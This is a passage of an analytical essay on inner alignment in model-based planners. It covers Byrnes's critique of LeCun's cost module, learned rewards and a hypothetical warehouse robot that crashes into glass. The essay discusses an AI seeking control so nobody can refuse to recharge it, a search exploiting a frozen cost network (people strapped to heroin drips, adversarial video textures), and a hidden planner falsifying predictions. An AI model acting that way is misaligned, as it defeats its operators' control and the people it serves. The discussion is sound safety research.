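That reply relies on AlphaZero having the exact rules of the game. A planner with a learned world model doesn't have them, so more search brings it closer to the best plan according to the model, even where the model is wrong. Deeper search can therefore correct a bad value estimate but not the world model's error about glass.

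### When the planner has to learn its reward

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) that a planner can fail to pursue its reward even when planning is part of its code. This extends Mikulik's slogan "Utility ≠ Reward", which originally referred to optimizers that emerge in training. Byrnes considers agents that only observe the rewards they receive and can't query the true reward function about hypothetical states. From these rewards they learn a reward model, which predicts immediate rewards, and a value function, which predicts longer-term rewards. The planner then chooses whatever those two predictors rate highly.

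To show how this can go wrong, Byrnes imagines an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. Suppose the agent rates an outcome at 10 points, but the actual reward is −5. The demon then makes the outcome less desirable. It doesn't understand the world, so it uses crude rules, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Once the desires predict the rewards accurately, the demon stops, even if the agent has come to want something that merely accompanies the reward.

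For example, a robot that learned its reward from trips to bay A might come to value crossing a yellow line in front of the bay. If every trip crosses the line, the robot's predictions are correct, so nothing changes them. It might later drive to a yellow line somewhere else. This is the same failure as in CoinRun, but in a system with an explicit planner and a reward function that was correct throughout.

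The argument doesn't apply to the partition robot because its planner can apply the engineers' formula to any state the world model predicts. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the related point that ordinary reinforcement learning agents don't necessarily plan to maximize future reward, but people can design planners that do. An explicit reward therefore prevents learned objectives only if the planner uses that reward directly. If a planner uses a hand-written formula for the next five steps and a learned value for everything after that, its objective is partly learned.

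### LeCun's cost module

LeCun's own design includes a learned part of this kind, a trainable critic that estimates future costs. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the critic is part of a cost module that also includes an "intrinsic cost", which measures immediate discomfort such as damage to the agent. Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it.

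Byrnes criticizes the module in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's 2022 paper, which proposed the design, suggests drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure in human company. Byrnes objects that some of these would set the system against its operators. For example, an AI that wants a full battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger wouldn't be enough, because almost any strong goal gives an AI similar reasons to seek control.

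The paper also doesn't explain how to compute the social drives, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People could rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network inside the cost module. Byrnes suspects the network would give excellent scores to a scene in which the AI has strapped people into beds and put them on heroin drips. The AI might also learn to make videos with strange textures that get abnormally high scores.

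A frozen cost network can still be wrong. The critic can also misjudge plans unlike any it has encountered. In both cases, the search selects for high ratings, so it tends to find plans that are rated too highly. Byrnes associates the cost network's errors with outer alignment and the critic's with inner alignment.

Neither of these problems requires a false prediction about the world. A planner built to LeCun's design could therefore have three learned parts whose errors its search can exploit: the world model, the cost network and the critic. With a hand-written cost and no critic, the world model would be the only such part, as in the partition robot. That is an improvement, but it may be hard to keep in systems that need to plan far ahead or pursue goals nobody can write as a formula.

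Byrnes admits that the argument is partly guesswork about a brief passage. Byrnes also says that LeCun's list of drives would be easy to improve, but knows of no version that gives a strong reason to expect safety. LeCun accepted some of this in 2025, when he said that guardrail design is unsolved. Their bigger disagreement is about priorities. Byrnes thinks researchers should stop other work on such an architecture until they have solved the problem, whereas LeCun expects to solve it while developing the architecture.

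The hierarchical version of LeCun's design adds another source of learned objectives. In the 2026 lecture's example, the top level plans a trip from New York to Paris and gives the next level down the subgoal of reaching the airport. If the top level's model is wrong, that subgoal can be as useless as the hallucinated targets that Zhao and colleagues studied.

### Could the world model contain a planner?

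Inner alignment originally concerned optimizers that training produces by accident. In LeCun's design, the engineers build the planner themselves. But the world model is a trained network, and one reader of the 2022 paper asked whether its trainable parts might contain optimizers of their own.

World models might plan in a harmless sense. To predict where a forklift driver will go, a world model may have to work out which route would suit the driver, but it uses that planning only to make a prediction. The planning would become dangerous if a planner inside the model used its predictions to steer the robot, for example by predicting that a blocked route was clear.

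In the comments on the LeCun post, Byrnes calls a planner hidden in the world model one of the "more exotic" failures. Byrnes thinks it is quite unlikely in model-based systems and that engineers could prevent it effectively. Byrnes sees the main danger as the system making and carrying out a harmful plan while every part works as intended. Another commenter finds the names of the parts misleading, because values and planning could end up in the world model unless engineers took care to prevent it, and the critic and the "actor", which proposes actions, could each learn some planning and prediction. The commenter agrees that some versions of the hidden planner are unlikely, but adds that the system could fail in plainer ways, since the critic may never learn to estimate values well and the actor may never learn to maximize the critic's estimates.

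Neither of them offered experimental evidence. Byrnes's view seems more plausible for a robot whose model learned only to predict, because a hidden planner that distorted predictions would normally have increased the training error. But training can't penalize distortions in situations that never appear in the data, and a reward swap can lead the robot into those situations. From the outside, such a distortion would look like ordinary exploitation. Correcting the model might reveal the difference. If the model has an ordinary error about glass, the crashes stop once the engineers fix it, whereas a hidden planner might produce another false prediction that led the robot to the same place.

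### Learning from failed predictions

In his 2026 lecture, LeCun responds to the problem of wrong world models by advising researchers to use reinforcement learning only when planning "doesn't yield the predicted outcome", and then to adjust the world model or the critic. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he compares this to science, where a failed prediction means the model needs to change. The advice suits the partition robot because it leaves the correct reward alone and repairs the faulty part.

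But the robot has to fail first. LeCun also expects future systems to predict how reliable their own predictions are, which might warn the robot about the glass. In the same conversation, however, he suggests using that ability for curiosity, so that a system unsure what an action will do takes the action, observes the result and corrects its model, as babies do when they throw toys from a highchair. This works for toys, but a planner would need to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution around glass, and one objective can't easily encourage both curiosity and caution.

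Some methods learn from fewer failures. In the version of *CMAX* for small problems, the planner takes one action at a time and compares the result with the prediction. If they differ, it adds that state and action to a list of incorrectly modeled transitions, which its cost function penalizes from then on. The model's dynamics never change. The partition robot would avoid a spot after one collision there, whereas a robot that slowly revised its 0.9 estimate might need seven. But the list contains only exact combinations of state and action, so the robot could collide five times with a partition that has five panes.

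*When World Models Lie* (2026) corrects the guardrail instead. A function trained on safe and unsafe examples scores the model's internal states, and a score below zero means failure. Prediction errors can make this safety estimate overconfident, so the method uses observations during operation to estimate the errors and adjust the score. This should help when errors build up gradually, but the partition robot observes nothing unexpected until it hits the glass, so there would be no error to detect in time.

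Updating the world model may also conflict with keeping guardrails immutable. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that the cost module probably reads the world model's internal representation, not raw images. Byrnes replied that this representation changes as the model learns, while the module is supposed to stay fixed. If a guardrail reads the distance to the nearest person from a particular number in the representation, that number might mean something else after further training, and the unchanged guardrail would no longer protect people. Another commenter suggested that the highest levels of the model should change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people and safety modules could keep up. Slower changes would also delay corrections to the model. Freezing the model, as in a reward swap, keeps the guardrail's inputs stable but leaves the model's errors in place.

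### What separate parts make possible

Byrnes doubts LeCun's safety claim but accepts that separating the world model from the objective has another advantage. Even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside each part, engineers know which part predicts and which evaluates, where each is stored and how it changes. That allows interventions that would be harder in a single network, including the swaps of model and reward that identified the partition robot's fault.

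Byrnes's 2021 post goes further, describing a design in which several learned "assessment functions" each estimate one consequence of a plan, and a simple, readable function combines their estimates into a score. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar. One assessment might estimate how much food a plan will provide, which counts in the plan's favor when a person is hungry and against it when they are full. With this design, a supervisor could change an AI's goals directly, though Byrnes has no detailed plan for building it.

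Turning that wheel is a reward swap, so the control that makes these systems attractive can also expose old errors in the learned assessments.

Readable assessments could still help engineers catch an error before it did damage. If the display for a new plan showed "arrival 90%, damage 0%" beside a route through a glass partition, someone who knew the building would probably stop the robot. They would need to check only the plan the search selected, not the thousands it rejected. Such checks are less promising when a false prediction looks realistic, as it did in most of the failed plans that Tian and colleagues examined.

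### How the classification changes the claim

The partition robot's plan didn't serve the reward and its guardrail didn't protect the glass, however we classify the crash. The classifications differ on whether the robot was inner aligned when it crashed. LeCun, Turner and Byrnes don't discuss such a case, so the answers here come from applying the definitions.

If the crash is a capability failure, the explicit reward settled inner alignment, because the robot pursued the objective it was given but was wrong about the world. Inner alignment then guarantees much less than "safe by design" suggests, since safety also depends on every prediction that could change the planner's choice. LeCun's comparison with jet engines fits this view fairly well, as engineers make machines reliable by finding and removing faults. But an aircraft maker tests an engine for the conditions in which it will fly,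 whereas a reward swap can put an old model in new conditions without visibly changing it.

If the crash is a goal failure, an explicit reward does not solve inner alignment, and engineers can't tell whether a planner is aligned by reading its reward code. They would have to show that its behavior serves the objective in reality, which requires a sufficiently accurate world model. Strangely, this means that if builders installed a glass partition in a warehouse where the robot used to drive freely, the robot would become misaligned even though nobody had changed its code or its model.

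Byrnes's definition of inner alignment could support either answer. It requires that the appeal of an imagined plan "actually tracks its expected future Intrinsic Cost". The partition robot gives its plan a value of 0.59, but the plan earns nothing. The robot fails the test if "expected" refers to the average real outcome, but passes if it refers to the outcome the robot's own model predicts. Byrnes was writing about errors in the critic, where this distinction matters less.

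If exploitation is a category of its own, the explicit reward settles inner alignment, but engineers still have to check the predictions behind the guardrails, as well as those behind the chosen plan, after every reward swap.
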